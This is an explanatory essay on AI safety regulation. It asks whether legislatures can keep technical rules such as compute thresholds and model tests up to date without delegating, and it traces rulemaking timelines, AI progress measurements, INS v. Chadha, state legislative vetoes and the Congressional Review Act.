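# Whether Legislatures Can Keep Technical AI Safety Rules Up to Date Without Delegating

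## How safety rules are made and changed, and why speed matters

Technical safety requirements are legal standards precise enough for an engineer to check, such as a ceiling on lead in drinking water or a list of tests that a company must run on an artificial intelligence (AI) model before releasing it. Legislatures can write these standards into law themselves, but more often they have left the details to an expert agency, partly because the details change more often than legislators care to vote on them. Keeping the details current is harder for AI because leading models improve within months, while a bill can easily take years. Details written into a statute may be out of date before it takes effect. Legislators can instead use *delegation*, in which a statute gives an agency or other body the power to make binding rules, but they then lose some control over what the law requires. Whether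 a legislature can do without delegation depends first on how statutes and delegated rules are made.

### One requirement, two routes

A *statute* is a law that the legislature passes. A *rule*, or regulation, is a generally applicable, binding requirement that an agency issues under a statute. Companies must obey both, and the two can look identical to them, but an agency can rewrite the rules it wrote, while changing the text of a statute takes the legislature.

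Suppose the US Congress wants every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to test, before release, whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Some state laws already use this figure. It is a *compute threshold*, the amount of training computation above which a law applies to a model. Computation is only a stand-in for danger, but it is practical to use because a developer can count operations before anybody has tested what the finished model can do.

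To put this requirement in a statute, a member of Congress introduces a bill, which goes to a committee. Most bills go no further. If the committee takes the bill up, its members may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full chamber. The House and the Senate must then pass identical wording, so they often have to negotiate after passing different versions. In the Senate, opponents can usually delay a bill until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each house. Constitutional lawyers call the passage through both houses *bicameralism* and the submission to the President *presentment*. A bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its two-year term has to start again.

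Amending a law takes the same steps as passing it, even if the amendment only changes a threshold from 10^26 to 10^27. Congress can complete those steps very quickly. The bill that became the USA PATRIOT Act went from introduction to signature in three days in October 2001. Congress can also leave a technical law alone for decades. It did not overhaul the core provisions of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 until 2016. These times vary too widely for an average to mean much. The steps themselves need only days, and the rest of the time is spent getting enough people to care and then to agree.

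On the other route, Congress passes a shorter statute that orders companies to test powerful models and empowers an agency to decide which models count as powerful and which tests are sufficient. The agency then makes a rule. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), divides that work into three phases. In the first, staff identify the problem, gather data and get their managers' approval to proceed. In the second, they draft the rule, with a preamble explaining the reasons for it and an analysis of its effects. If the rule is significant, most agencies must send the draft to a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, for a review that typically takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. The agency then publishes the proposal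 and invites public comment. In the third phase, the agency answers the comments by changing the text or explaining why it has not, sends a significant rule back for White House review, and publishes the final version.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the basic steps of *notice-and-comment rulemaking*. A final rule generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. For a major rule, usually one with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, the wait is 60 days.

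Even after an agency publishes a rule, a company that objects can sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its statute, skipped a required step or reasoned badly from the evidence. In 2024 the Supreme Court also ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so judges now interpret the statute themselves (Revesz, *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*, 2025).

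### How long a rule takes

Estimates of how long it takes to make a rule range from about one year to more than four. Much of the variation arises because researchers timed different rules and started counting at different points in the process.

GAO randomly selected 16 significant rules that four agencies issued between 2006 and 2008 and timed each from the agency's own starting point. The rules took just over four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The average was just over one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission, just over three at the Department of Transportation, five and a half at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and seven at the Food and Drug Administration. For most of the rules, the work before the public proposal took at least as long as everything after it. The sample was small, and GAO warned that it did not represent all agencies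 or all rules.

Two larger counts start later, when a rule first appears on the government's published agenda of planned regulations. Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stronger regulation, found that economically significant rules took about 2.5 years on average and almost four at the EPA, as summarized in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The average rose to 4.4 years when an agency asked for views before drafting a proposal, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*. The extra stage may cause the delay, or agencies may use it for harder rules, and Legal Planet saw no way to tell which. *What Regulatory Ossification*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, examined 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014 and found a median of 401 days, with 46.3 percent finished in under a year.

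These findings conflict less than they appear to. Public Citizen reported averages and Cato reported a median. A few very slow rules raise an average more than a median, and 40 of the 361 rules in Cato's sample took more than five years. The sample also included 22 rules that agencies issued without proposing them first, and excluding those raises the median to 440 days. Neither group's figures include the delay when an agency loses in court, because Cato deliberately left out litigation and Public Citizen also measured the time to complete a rule.

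Agencies make rules at very different speeds. Cato found that the median rule from the office that runs Medicare took just over a year, while the four rules from the workplace-safety agency took a decade on average. A first rule on testing AI models would be new, technical and contested, so it would fall nearer the slow end, although political priority can offset much of the delay. For example, agencies finished 61 major rules under the 2010 health-care and banking laws by the end of 2012.

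Agencies can also lawfully issue some rules without proposing them first. With "good cause", such as an emergency, an agency can issue an *interim final rule* at once and take comments afterwards. For uncontroversial matters, it can issue a *direct final rule*, which takes effect on a stated date unless somebody objects. Both are uncommon for important rules. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, of which agencies issued 128 by these two methods. Many of those responded to the COVID-19 pandemic, and outside the pandemic years the number was between two and ten a year. The direct final rule looks especially unpromising for AI, because an agency must withdraw the rule if it receives an adverse comment, and AI companies and their critics both have staff who write comments.

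### Four ways to change a number

If 10^26 turns out to be the wrong figure, a legislature has four ways to get it changed.

Legislators can amend the statute without delegating anything, but every amendment must pass both houses.

Legislators can instead write a formula into the statute, so that a number in the law changes without another vote. Congress does this with federal income-tax brackets, which rise with an index of consumer prices. An AI law could raise its threshold by a fixed percentage each year, or tie it to the largest training run on public record. As long as the official who applies the formula only does arithmetic, the legislature keeps its power. The procedure can also be simple. Agencies skip advance comment as "unnecessary" when a statute prescribes what the rule must contain, according to GAO. But legislators have to guess years ahead which quantity will keep tracking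 the danger. To apply the formula, someone must also decide what counts as one training run and estimate the operations that a company has not disclosed, and the more judgment this takes, the more power the legislature has delegated.

Letting an agency change the number is the plainest form of delegation. Congress can limit the agency's discretion by setting a range, listing the factors it must weigh, or fixing a date for review. Within those limits, the agency's choice binds companies without another vote.

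The remaining option is to adopt a standard that an outside body maintains, as American states and cities do with the National Electrical Code, which a private association revises every three years. If a law adopts a specific edition, such as the 2026 one, it delegates nothing, because legislators could read what they were voting for, but it goes out of date just as a number written into the statute would. Adopting the standard "as amended from time to time" keeps the law current without new legislation, but it gives the outside body power to change what the law requires. If that body is private, the law is also open to constitutional challenge in the United States.

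### How fast AI moves

The choice among these four would matter little if the technology changed only once a decade. Two measurements give an idea of how fast it changes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates their *time horizon*. It explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50 percent chance of success. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, and a model with an eight-hour horizon usually finishes an eight-hour task much sooner than a person would. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving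 rapidly*, that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year.

At that rate, horizons would lengthen nearly 13-fold over Cato's median of 401 days and about 10,000-fold over GAO's four years. The second figure is better taken as a reason to distrust long extrapolations than as a prediction.

The other measurement is of price. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering a question from a PhD-level science exam with 75 percent accuracy cost about 30 cents; under 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The cost of a newly reached level of performance falls about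 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. The detailed measurements behind the 13-fold figure start in 2023, and the evidence for earlier years is coarser (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*).

Neither figure can serve as a timetable for revising the law. Time horizons come mostly from software tasks, and METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a computer screen. A tenfold increase is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. When Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the estimates for 26 AIs, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than real ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and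 Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their levels. When the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human timings in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

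Epoch's figure has a different limit. It tracks the price of using a model to reach a fixed score, which affects how many people can afford a given ability. It does not measure how much computation a developer needs to train a dangerous model, which is what a compute threshold depends on.

More basically, the pace of AI does not by itself determine how often a law needs revision. A law needs changing when it starts to cover the wrong models or require the wrong things, and how soon that happens depends on its wording. A rule that says "test every model with a time horizon above eight hours" could cover far more models than its drafters intended within a year, while "test every model before release" would not go out of date however many times the time horizon doubled.

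### What ages and what lasts

A fixed compute threshold can go out of date in two ways. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so the threshold begins to miss models that legislators meant to cover. As budgets grow, more models exceed the threshold, including some well behind the leaders. Any law that assumes only a handful of large companies hold a dangerous ability can also go out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

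Test methods may age faster still, as METR's work illustrates. METR published its first time-horizon measurements in March 2025, with a doubling time of around seven months. In January 2026 it replaced the task set, as *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes, and acknowledged that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it chose. By May 2026 it had posted a notice that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on the new set. A statute that named the original test would have been tied to one that METR replaced within a year, and any requirement indexed to the seven-month doubling would now be adjusting at about half the observed speed.

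Replacement tests also become more expensive as models improve. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. Whoever is responsible for keeping a test current needs a budget as well as legal authority.

Other parts of a safety law go out of date slowly. These include the duty to test, the duty to report serious accidents, liability for harm, and penalties, which mostly need adjusting for inflation. Legislators could reasonably expect to revisit these provisions after some years, whereas a threshold or a test may need attention after some months. But a duty that begins at public release, for example, does not cover a powerful model that a company keeps for internal use, and it would need rewriting if that practice spread.

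Some of the parts of AI law that go out of date fastest are also important, so a legislature can't delegate them all and still keep the substance for itself. A compute threshold, though seemingly a technical detail, decides which companies the law covers. An agency free to set it anywhere could exempt the whole industry without changing any of the duties in the law.

### Time and control

That leaves two measures for judging any arrangement, speed and control. Speed is the time from when someone with the power to start an update does so until the new text binds companies, including compulsory waiting periods and any suspension by a court. Control covers who can block the update before it takes effect, who can reverse it afterwards, and who is accountable for it.

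Ordinary legislation is slow to change, but control over it is strong and fairly easy to see. Either house can stop an amendment, as can the President unless Congress overrides the veto. Courts can undo it only on constitutional grounds, and voters know whom to blame. An ordinary agency rule is usually quicker to revise once the statute authorizing it exists, though often by less than people suppose. The White House can delay it, courts can set it aside on many more grounds, and Congress can overturn it with a new law. The officials who wrote it answer to the President and to congressional committees, and only indirectly to voters.

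An agency that can tighten a threshold in six weeks can usually loosen it just as quickly, perhaps under a new President with different views. The legislators who voted for the original law may have no say in either change.

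## The legislative veto and INS v. Chadha

For about fifty years, when Congress delegated a power, it often reserved a *legislative veto*, the right to cancel what an agency or the President did with that power without passing a new law. Some statutes gave the veto to both houses acting together, others to one house or even a single committee, and the President could not block the vote. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled the legislative veto unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress has been looking for substitutes ever since, and anyone who wants legislators to supervise technical rules has to work around the same decision.

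### The price of a delegation

The legislative veto began as a bargain between President Herbert Hoover, who wanted to reorganize the federal government, and Congress, which was reluctant to give him so much power. Hoover offered to let Congress review his plans, and a 1932 law gave him the authority on condition that either house could reject a plan within 60 days. Postell (2026), in *Chevron and Chadha*, notes that all of Hoover's plans failed this review. Before he left office, Hoover was questioning whether the veto was constitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), Franklin Roosevelt privately thought the veto in the Lend-Lease Act of 1941 was unconstitutional, but he signed the law without objecting in public. Presidents generally accepted legislative vetoes because they wanted the power that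 came with them.

In the 1970s, Congress began using vetoes to control regulation as well. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 contained more than a dozen, including one over fuel-economy standards for cars. Either house had 15 days to object to decisions the act called "energy actions". Postell reports that the executive branch submitted eleven of these and Congress overturned none, although several came to a recorded vote. The veto may have hardly mattered, or officials may have avoided submitting anything Congress would reject.

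Congress put 295 veto procedures into 196 statutes between 1932 and 1975, according to a count that the Supreme Court quoted in 1983. At least 163 of those procedures were added from 1970 onwards. The veto is appealing for technical rules because an agency could write and revise the details, and legislators who disliked the result could stop it with one vote.

### One man's deportation

INS v. Chadha, the case that ended the legislative veto, concerned immigration, where Congress had already tried deciding individual cases itself. Under a 1924 law, a deportable immigrant could lawfully stay only if Congress passed a private bill, a statute for a named person. In 1937 a congressman complained that the House had recently spent five and a half hours on four such bills and settled none of them. In 1940 Congress let the Attorney General suspend deportations unless both houses objected. In 1948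 it instead required both houses to approve each suspension. The Attorney General was sending Congress thousands of cases a year, and by 1949 the House Judiciary Committee was calling the requirement unworkable. A 1952 law therefore let a suspension stand unless either house voted against it.

Jagdish Rai Chadha, who came from Kenya and held a British passport, entered the United States on a student visa in 1966 and stayed after it expired in 1972. In June 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation, finding that he had lived in the country for over seven years, was of good character and would suffer extreme hardship if he had to leave. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), which acted for the Attorney General, reported the suspension to Congress. A year and a half later, a week before the deadline, the chairman of a House subcommittee introduced a resolution against six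 of the 340 people whose cases the committee had reviewed, including Chadha. The House passed it four days later without debate, a printed text or a recorded vote. It did not go to the Senate or the President. An immigration judge then ordered Chadha's deportation, and he challenged the veto in court. The INS agreed that the veto was unconstitutional, which left the two houses of Congress to defend it.

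Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six justices, started from the text of the Constitution, which requires every bill to pass both houses and go to the President. Another clause applies the same procedure to any order, resolution or vote that needs the agreement of both houses. The framers added it because James Madison worried that Congress would get around the President by calling a law something else. Burger therefore looked at the effect of the House's action, which was "altering the legal rights, duties, and relations of persons" outside the legislature. Chadha could have stayed if the House had not passed its resolution, but now he had to leave, and the Attorney General had to deport him. Congress could make such a change only by passing a law. Burger conceded that the veto was a convenient shortcut, but he thought that the framers had ranked other values above efficiency. Having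 delegated the decision, Congress had to abide by the results until it changed the statute.

One objection is that the Attorney General had also altered Chadha's legal position, and nobody thought he needed a vote of both houses. Burger answered in a footnote that the Attorney General was carrying out a statute that both houses had passed, within limits that courts could enforce, whereas nothing comparable restrained a single house. His answer is more persuasive for an official who decides whether one man meets a short list of conditions than for an agency directed by statute to make AI safe, because so vague an instruction gives courts few limits to enforce.

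Justice Byron White argued in dissent that agencies make rules with the force of law all the time, so the Constitution can't require every act with that force to go through both houses and the President. Building on this, Postell argues that if an agency makes law when it issues a rule, Congress should not have delegated the job, and if it doesn't, Congress isn't making law when it cancels the rule. He wants the Court to overrule *Chadha* unless it is prepared to put real limits on delegation. His logic is hard to fault, but the Court has not taken it up, and any statute written today has to satisfy Burger's test.

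Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Chadha should win, but on narrower grounds. In his view, the House had acted like a court by applying a legal standard to six named people, without giving them a hearing or a lawyer. He saw no need to decide whether Congress could veto a general rule. Under his reasoning, a veto over fuel-economy standards or tests for AI models might have survived.

White was more worried about what Congress would do next. He thought it now faced "a Hobson's choice" between two bad options. It could refuse to delegate and take on the hopeless task of writing statutes specific enough for every circumstance, or it could delegate and give up control to people nobody had elected. He thought more specific statutes were unrealistic, since legislators who agree that a problem needs solving often can't agree on the particulars. Even the experts had struggled to be specific. In 1979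 the INS proposed a list of factors for officials to weigh when using their discretion under various provisions of immigration law, but it dropped the idea two years later because it could not foresee all the factors that might matter. Drafters of AI tests would face a similar difficulty.

### How far the ruling reached

Two weeks after *Chadha*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the ruling to regulation. In *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Consumer Energy Council* (1983), it affirmed, without an opinion, lower-court decisions against two more legislative vetoes. One let either house block the extension of a natural-gas pricing scheme. The other let both houses together block Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rules, and Congress had used it against a rule on what used-car dealers must disclose to buyers. So Congress could not block a rule by a vote of both houses without presenting the measure to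 the President, even if the rule was general and came from an independent agency.

White dissented again, and his argument matters for any new safety standard. He wrote that when Congress vetoes a proposed rule, the law stays as it was, so there is no legislative change for the President to approve. He also thought the result perverse for independent agencies like the FTC, which the President does not control day to day, because without the veto they would answer directly to neither Congress nor the President.

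Congress then tried giving a decision to an official instead of a house or committee. Under a 1985 budget law, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, determined spending cuts that the President had to carry out. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court struck this down because Congress can remove the Comptroller General, and an officer under Congress's control may not execute the laws. The same reasoning would bar Congress from letting GAO set a binding compute threshold, regardless of its technical expertise. GAO could recommend a number, but an executive agency would have to adopt it or Congress would have to enact it.

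The next attempt was a board that could veto decisions by the authority that ran Washington's two airports. Its nine members were all members of Congress, supposedly serving "in their individual capacities" as representatives of airport users. The Supreme Court rejected the arrangement in 1991. Congress then replaced the veto with a power to make recommendations and opened membership to people who were not legislators, although the leaders of the two houses still controlled the lists of candidates. A federal appeals court rejected that version too, and Congress abolished the board in 1996.

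### The power without the check

By 1983 hundreds of statutes contained a legislative veto, and courts had to decide whether the rest of each statute remained valid without it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alaska Airlines, Inc. v. Brock* (1987). When Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, it required airlines to offer new jobs first to workers who had lost theirs because of deregulation. The Secretary of Labor could issue rules for the program, and either house of Congress could veto them. Fourteen airlines sued, arguing that because the veto was void, the hiring duty was void too.

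The justices ruled unanimously against the airlines. They held that a court removes an invalid clause and keeps the rest of the statute unless Congress would not have passed the rest without it. They acknowledged that some delegations might have been "so controversial or so broad" that Congress would have refused them without a strong check. This delegation was not that broad or controversial, because the statute spelled out who had to hire whom and left the Secretary little to decide. The test therefore depends on how much of the substance legislators wrote themselves.

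Courts have usually struck down the veto and left the delegated power in place, which gives the agency or the President more freedom than Congress agreed to give. The Congressional Research Service mentions one exception, a 1987 case in which an appeals court struck down both a presidential power to postpone spending and the veto attached to it.

The law on emergency economic powers originally let Congress end the President's use of those powers by a vote of both houses. Since *Chadha*, the President can veto any attempt to do so. *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!*, a Legal Planet post, quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's warning in the 2026 case on President Trump's tariffs that such a power "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve". It also argues that legislators would delegate more willingly if they could take a power back. If so, the loss of the veto may delay technical rules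 as well as speed them, because Congress may hesitate to empower an agency.

Drafters can avoid accidentally delegating unchecked power by adding an *inseverability clause*, which makes the delegation lapse if a court strikes down the veto. But a company that dislikes the rules can then bring down the whole program by challenging the veto in court, as the airlines tried to do.

### What Congress may still do

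The simplest lawful check is for Congress to require an agency to explain a planned rule to named committees and publish its evidence. This duty to report gives nobody the power to stop the rule, but it makes it harder for the agency to surprise legislators.

A *report-and-wait requirement* makes the agency notify Congress and then wait, say, 30 or 60 days before the rule takes effect, so that legislators have time to pass a law against it. Burger cited the device with approval. Congress had used it in 1973 to postpone new rules of evidence for the federal courts, which it later rewrote. White complained that Congress must hand over power without being sure that it can check the agency's use of that power, since stopping the agency still takes a new law.

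The length of a waiting period depends on how Congress counts the days. Some statutes count only days when Congress is in session, and 60 of those can take several months. The Congressional Research Service points out that a statute can allow interim measures during the review, so a law on AI could let a new test apply provisionally. A statute can also let Congress end the wait early by passing a resolution of approval.

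Even a long waiting period may be too short to pass an ordinary bill, so Congress sometimes adds a fast track for a *joint resolution*, which must pass both houses and go to the President as a bill does. The statute may prescribe the resolution's wording, take it away from a committee that doesn't act on it, and limit debate so that a Senate minority can't block the vote. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 provides such a procedure for agency rules in general. The President can still veto the resolution, and a President who supports the rule normally will. Opponents then need two-thirds of both houses. A resolution of disapproval is therefore most useful after a change of President, or against a body that the President does not control.

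Congress can instead require both houses to approve a rule before it takes effect, as the proposed REINS Act would do for major rules. This gives legislators much more control, but a useful update can then fail because Congress is busy with something else.

A *sunset clause* ends the delegated power itself on a set date. Either house can let the whole power expire by doing nothing, and the President can't extend it alone, but Congress can't use the clause to remove a single bad rule. Madison suggested something similar at the Constitutional Convention, where he said Congress might limit how long doubtful laws lasted so that they would need renewal instead of repeal. For AI, a sunset would also force legislators to reconsider a power they had granted before they knew what the technology would do.

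Expiry can remove rules indiscriminately, though. Idaho used to let all its agency rules lapse every year unless the legislature renewed them. In 2019 the legislature failed to pass the renewal bill, and the state's entire administrative code expired (Seifter and Clinger, 2023, *Unpacking State Legislative Vetoes*). The governor could reinstate rules temporarily, and by the end of the year he reported that the state had cut or simplified three-quarters of them.

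### Waits that Congress can extend

A fixed waiting period raises no apparent constitutional problem, but it is less clear whether Congress may lengthen one by its own vote. A 2017 law on sanctions against Russia normally makes the President wait 30 days before taking certain actions. If both houses pass a resolution of disapproval in that time, the President must keep waiting while he considers it and, if he vetoes it, for a further period so that Congress can try to override him.

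This looks doubtful on a literal reading of *Chadha*, because Congress changes what the President may do before any new law exists. In its favor, the extra time is short and serves only to let Congress finish the procedure that *Chadha* requires. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

Lower courts have considered similar delays. Under a 1984 law, a company that loses a government contract can protest to the Comptroller General, and the contract generally goes on hold until he makes a recommendation. At first he could also extend the hold. Two appeals courts upheld this arrangement in the 1980s, stressing that he could take only as long as the protest required, that officials could go ahead in urgent cases, and that his recommendation did not bind the agency. The court that heard the second airports case reached the opposite result. In that case, the board chose whether to start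 the delay, and the airport authority could not override it.

These cases suggest that a delay is legally safer if something outside Congress triggers it and the agency can go ahead in an emergency. A clause that let a committee chair add 60 days to the wait for a new AI test would have neither feature.

### Vetoes that work without the law

Congress also kept enacting vetoes that no court would enforce. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of nearly 1,000 between the 1983 decision and the end of 2013. That figure is inflated, because it seems to include clauses that Congress repeats in its spending laws every year, but Congress still enacts such vetoes. A spending law for 2026 requires the House and Senate appropriations committees to approve certain charges.

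Agencies often still comply with legislative veto provisions. The Pentagon asks congressional committees for approval before it moves money from one purpose to another, although it has had no enforceable duty to do so since 1983. GAO found that these requests rose after the decision, from roughly 40 a year to nearly 70, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Could Just Say What It Delegates* (2026). The Foundation attributes this to officials not wanting to annoy the committees, which write laws affecting the Pentagon every year. The numbers don't show how often committees refused, but they are good evidence that the practice continued after it lost its legal basis.

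An AI agency that depended on an annual budget might drop a testing standard after a sharp letter from the appropriations committee. This kind of control would be quick but bad for accountability, because the public might never learn why the agency dropped the standard. It would also give influence to the legislators who control the agency's funding, who may know little about AI.

### Vetoes in the states

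*Chadha* interprets the federal Constitution, so each state can decide for itself whether to allow a legislative veto. Seifter and Clinger, of the University of Wisconsin Law School, surveyed all fifty states and found a legislative veto over agency rules in 24. The table shows their classification as of December 2024. Many states use more than one method, so the rows add up to more than fifty.

| Type of review | What legislators can do | States |
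|---|---|---|
| Strong-form veto | Reject a rule outright, by a vote of both houses (7 states) or of a committee (8) | 15 |
| Temporary suspension | Hold up a rule while they consider a bill against it | 15 |
| Ratification | Stop a rule by not passing a law to approve or extend it | 6 |
| Objection that needs an answer | Halt a rule until the agency or governor responds | 15 |
| Objection that shifts the burden | Make the agency prove in a later lawsuit that the rule is valid | 6 |
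| Advisory review | Comment, and otherwise pass an ordinary law | 8 |
| No formal role | Pass an ordinary law | 7 |

Three states with prominent AI laws are not among the 24. California's legislature has no formal role in reviewing rules, New York's has an advisory role, and Colorado's rules typically expire after a year unless the legislature extends them.

State courts have mostly reached the same conclusion as the Supreme Court. The highest courts of at least nine states have struck down vetoes over agency rules, and only Idaho's has upheld a general veto based on statute alone. Its judges reasoned, much as White had, that rulemaking is always subordinate to the legislature. States can also authorize the veto by amending their constitutions, as voters in Connecticut, Iowa, Nevada and New Jersey have done. Voters elsewhere have rejected more such amendments than they have passed.

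Wisconsin's legislature had one of the strongest committee vetoes, and used it against a technical safety standard. In 2023 its rules committee blocked an update to the state building code, which the committee's Republican co-chair said went beyond what the legislature had intended, according to PBS Wisconsin's *Evers, Republicans and the fight over state government power*. If the committee objected indefinitely to a proposed rule, the agency could not issue it unless the legislature passed a law allowing it. The committee could also repeatedly suspend a rule already in force. Seifter and Clinger found that it had used these powers to stretch one rulemaking that would normally take about 13 months to more than three years, and then to suspend the finished rule.

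Governor Tony Evers, a Democrat, took the legislature to court. He had already won a related case, by six votes to one, over a finance committee's power to block conservation spending (State Democracy Research Initiative, 2025). In a broader ruling, *Tony Evers v. Howard Marklein* (2025), a majority of four justices on the Wisconsin Supreme Court struck down all five committee powers he had challenged. *Evers v. Marklein II* (Grosz, 2025), a briefing for the state legislature, explains that the court overruled its 1992 and 2020 decisions, which had treated committee review as cooperation between the branches, and adopted the test from *Chadha*.

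The Wisconsin court was stricter than the federal courts in one respect. It struck down even the initial pause of at least 30 days during which the committee reviewed a rule, reasoning that a brief violation of the constitution is still a violation. Grosz warns that this casts doubt on other steps that make agencies wait for the legislature. Evers told agencies to submit rules for publication without waiting for committee review, and Hamilton Consulting's *Separation of Powers and Rulemaking Dispute Continues* reports that they soon submitted 27, including 13 that had not been reviewed.

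Maine has a milder system that would suit technical rules better. Whenever the legislature delegates, it must label the resulting rules either "routine technical" or "major substantive". An agency adopts routine technical rules without legislative review but must submit major substantive rules to the legislature. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a submitted rule takes effect if the legislature does not act. To reject it, both houses must pass a measure that the governor then signs. Seifter and Clinger class Maine as advisory for that reason, although a major substantive rule apparently has to wait for the review to end. Under such a system, an AI law could label changes to a compute threshold as major substantive and the format of test reports as routine technical. The legislature would then spend its time on the choices that matter most to it, if it had labelled the rules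 correctly at the start.

### A committee veto over AI tests

Suppose Congress passes a law that lets an agency set testing standards for frontier models, and each new standard takes effect after 30 days unless the House Science Committee votes against it. The agency finds that its test for help with biological weapons has become too easy and issues a harder one, but the committee votes against it.

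Under *Chadha*, the committee's vote to block the new standard has no legal force. The vote would affect parties outside the legislature, releasing companies from a duty they were about to have and taking from the agency a power the statute gave it. But only some members of one house have voted, and the President has had no part. The committee's lawyers could borrow Justice White's argument that blocking a new standard leaves the law unchanged, but the Court rejected that argument when it struck down the veto over FTC rules. In the European Union, by contrast, a single legislative chamber may block a delegated rule.

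A group that wanted the harder test could sue, and the court would probably strike down the committee's veto and let the standard take effect. The rest of the law would be safest if Congress had required testing in the statute and left the methods to the agency, as in the airline case. If Congress had done little more than tell the agency to regulate dangerous AI, a company could argue that Congress would never have granted that power without the veto, and ask the court to strike down the power too.

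Under a lawful version, the agency would report the new test to both houses and wait 30 days. Congress would have a fast track for passing a joint resolution against the test, and the agency's power would have an expiry date. The wait would do little harm, because at the growth rate METR reported in November 2026, time horizons lengthen by only about a fifth in 30 days. But the committee would lose its power to decide. If the President supported the harder test, committee members would have to persuade two-thirds of both houses to stop it.

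## The Congressional Review Act and the proposal for prior approval

Congress already has a fast-track procedure for overturning agency rules, so a law on AI testing would not have to create one. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 covers most rules that federal agencies issue. It satisfies *Chadha* because a resolution against a rule must pass both houses and go to the President. An alternative proposal, the REINS Act, would prevent the most expensive rules from taking effect until Congress approves them.

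### From submission to signature

Before a rule can take effect, the agency must send it to both houses and to GAO with a short description and a proposed effective date. The Act, whose text is in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking* (2016), delays major rules by 60 days. Other rules take effect on their normal schedule. An agency with good cause to skip public comment can avoid the wait. The President can also lift it by executive order for an emergency or for national security, and either reason would be easy to argue for a rule on dangerous AI models. Congress can still cancel a rule already in force.

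Members of either house have 60 days after Congress receives a rule to introduce a joint resolution against it. The Act fixes the resolution's wording, which names the agency and the rule and declares that "such rule shall have no force or effect".

A disapproval resolution's main advantage over an ordinary bill is in the Senate. If the responsible committee has not acted 20 days after the rule arrives, 30 senators can remove the resolution from it by petition. The Act then limits debate to ten hours, forbids amendments and guarantees a vote, so a simple majority is enough. This fast track is available for 60 days on which the Senate meets. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2021) explains that the House has no equivalent, and that a resolution its majority leaders dislike will probably never reach the floor.

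An agency can't escape review by submitting a rule just before Congress adjourns. If it submits the rule with fewer than 60 working days left in either house's session, the review periods start again on the 15th working day of the next session. The Congressional Research Service's *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning of the ... "Lookback" Period* (2026) estimated that rules submitted from that date qualified for a second review in 2026, with the Senate's fast-track procedure available until late May. A rule submitted in late August 2025 was therefore at risk for about nine months. This carry-over happens every year, but it matters most when a new President has just taken office.

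Once both houses pass a resolution, the President signs or vetoes it. After a veto, a major rule still cannot take effect until one house fails to override the veto or 30 session days pass. The 2017 sanctions law on Russia extends its waiting period in much the same way.

If the resolution becomes law, the rule legally counts as never having taken effect. The agency may not reissue it "in substantially the same form", or issue a new rule that is substantially the same, unless a later law specifically authorizes it. The Act also bars courts from reviewing any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. Most courts have read this as barring claims that an agency ignored the Act. Two appeals courts have still heard and rejected constitutional challenges to the Act itself, according to *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026).

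### Forty-three cancellations

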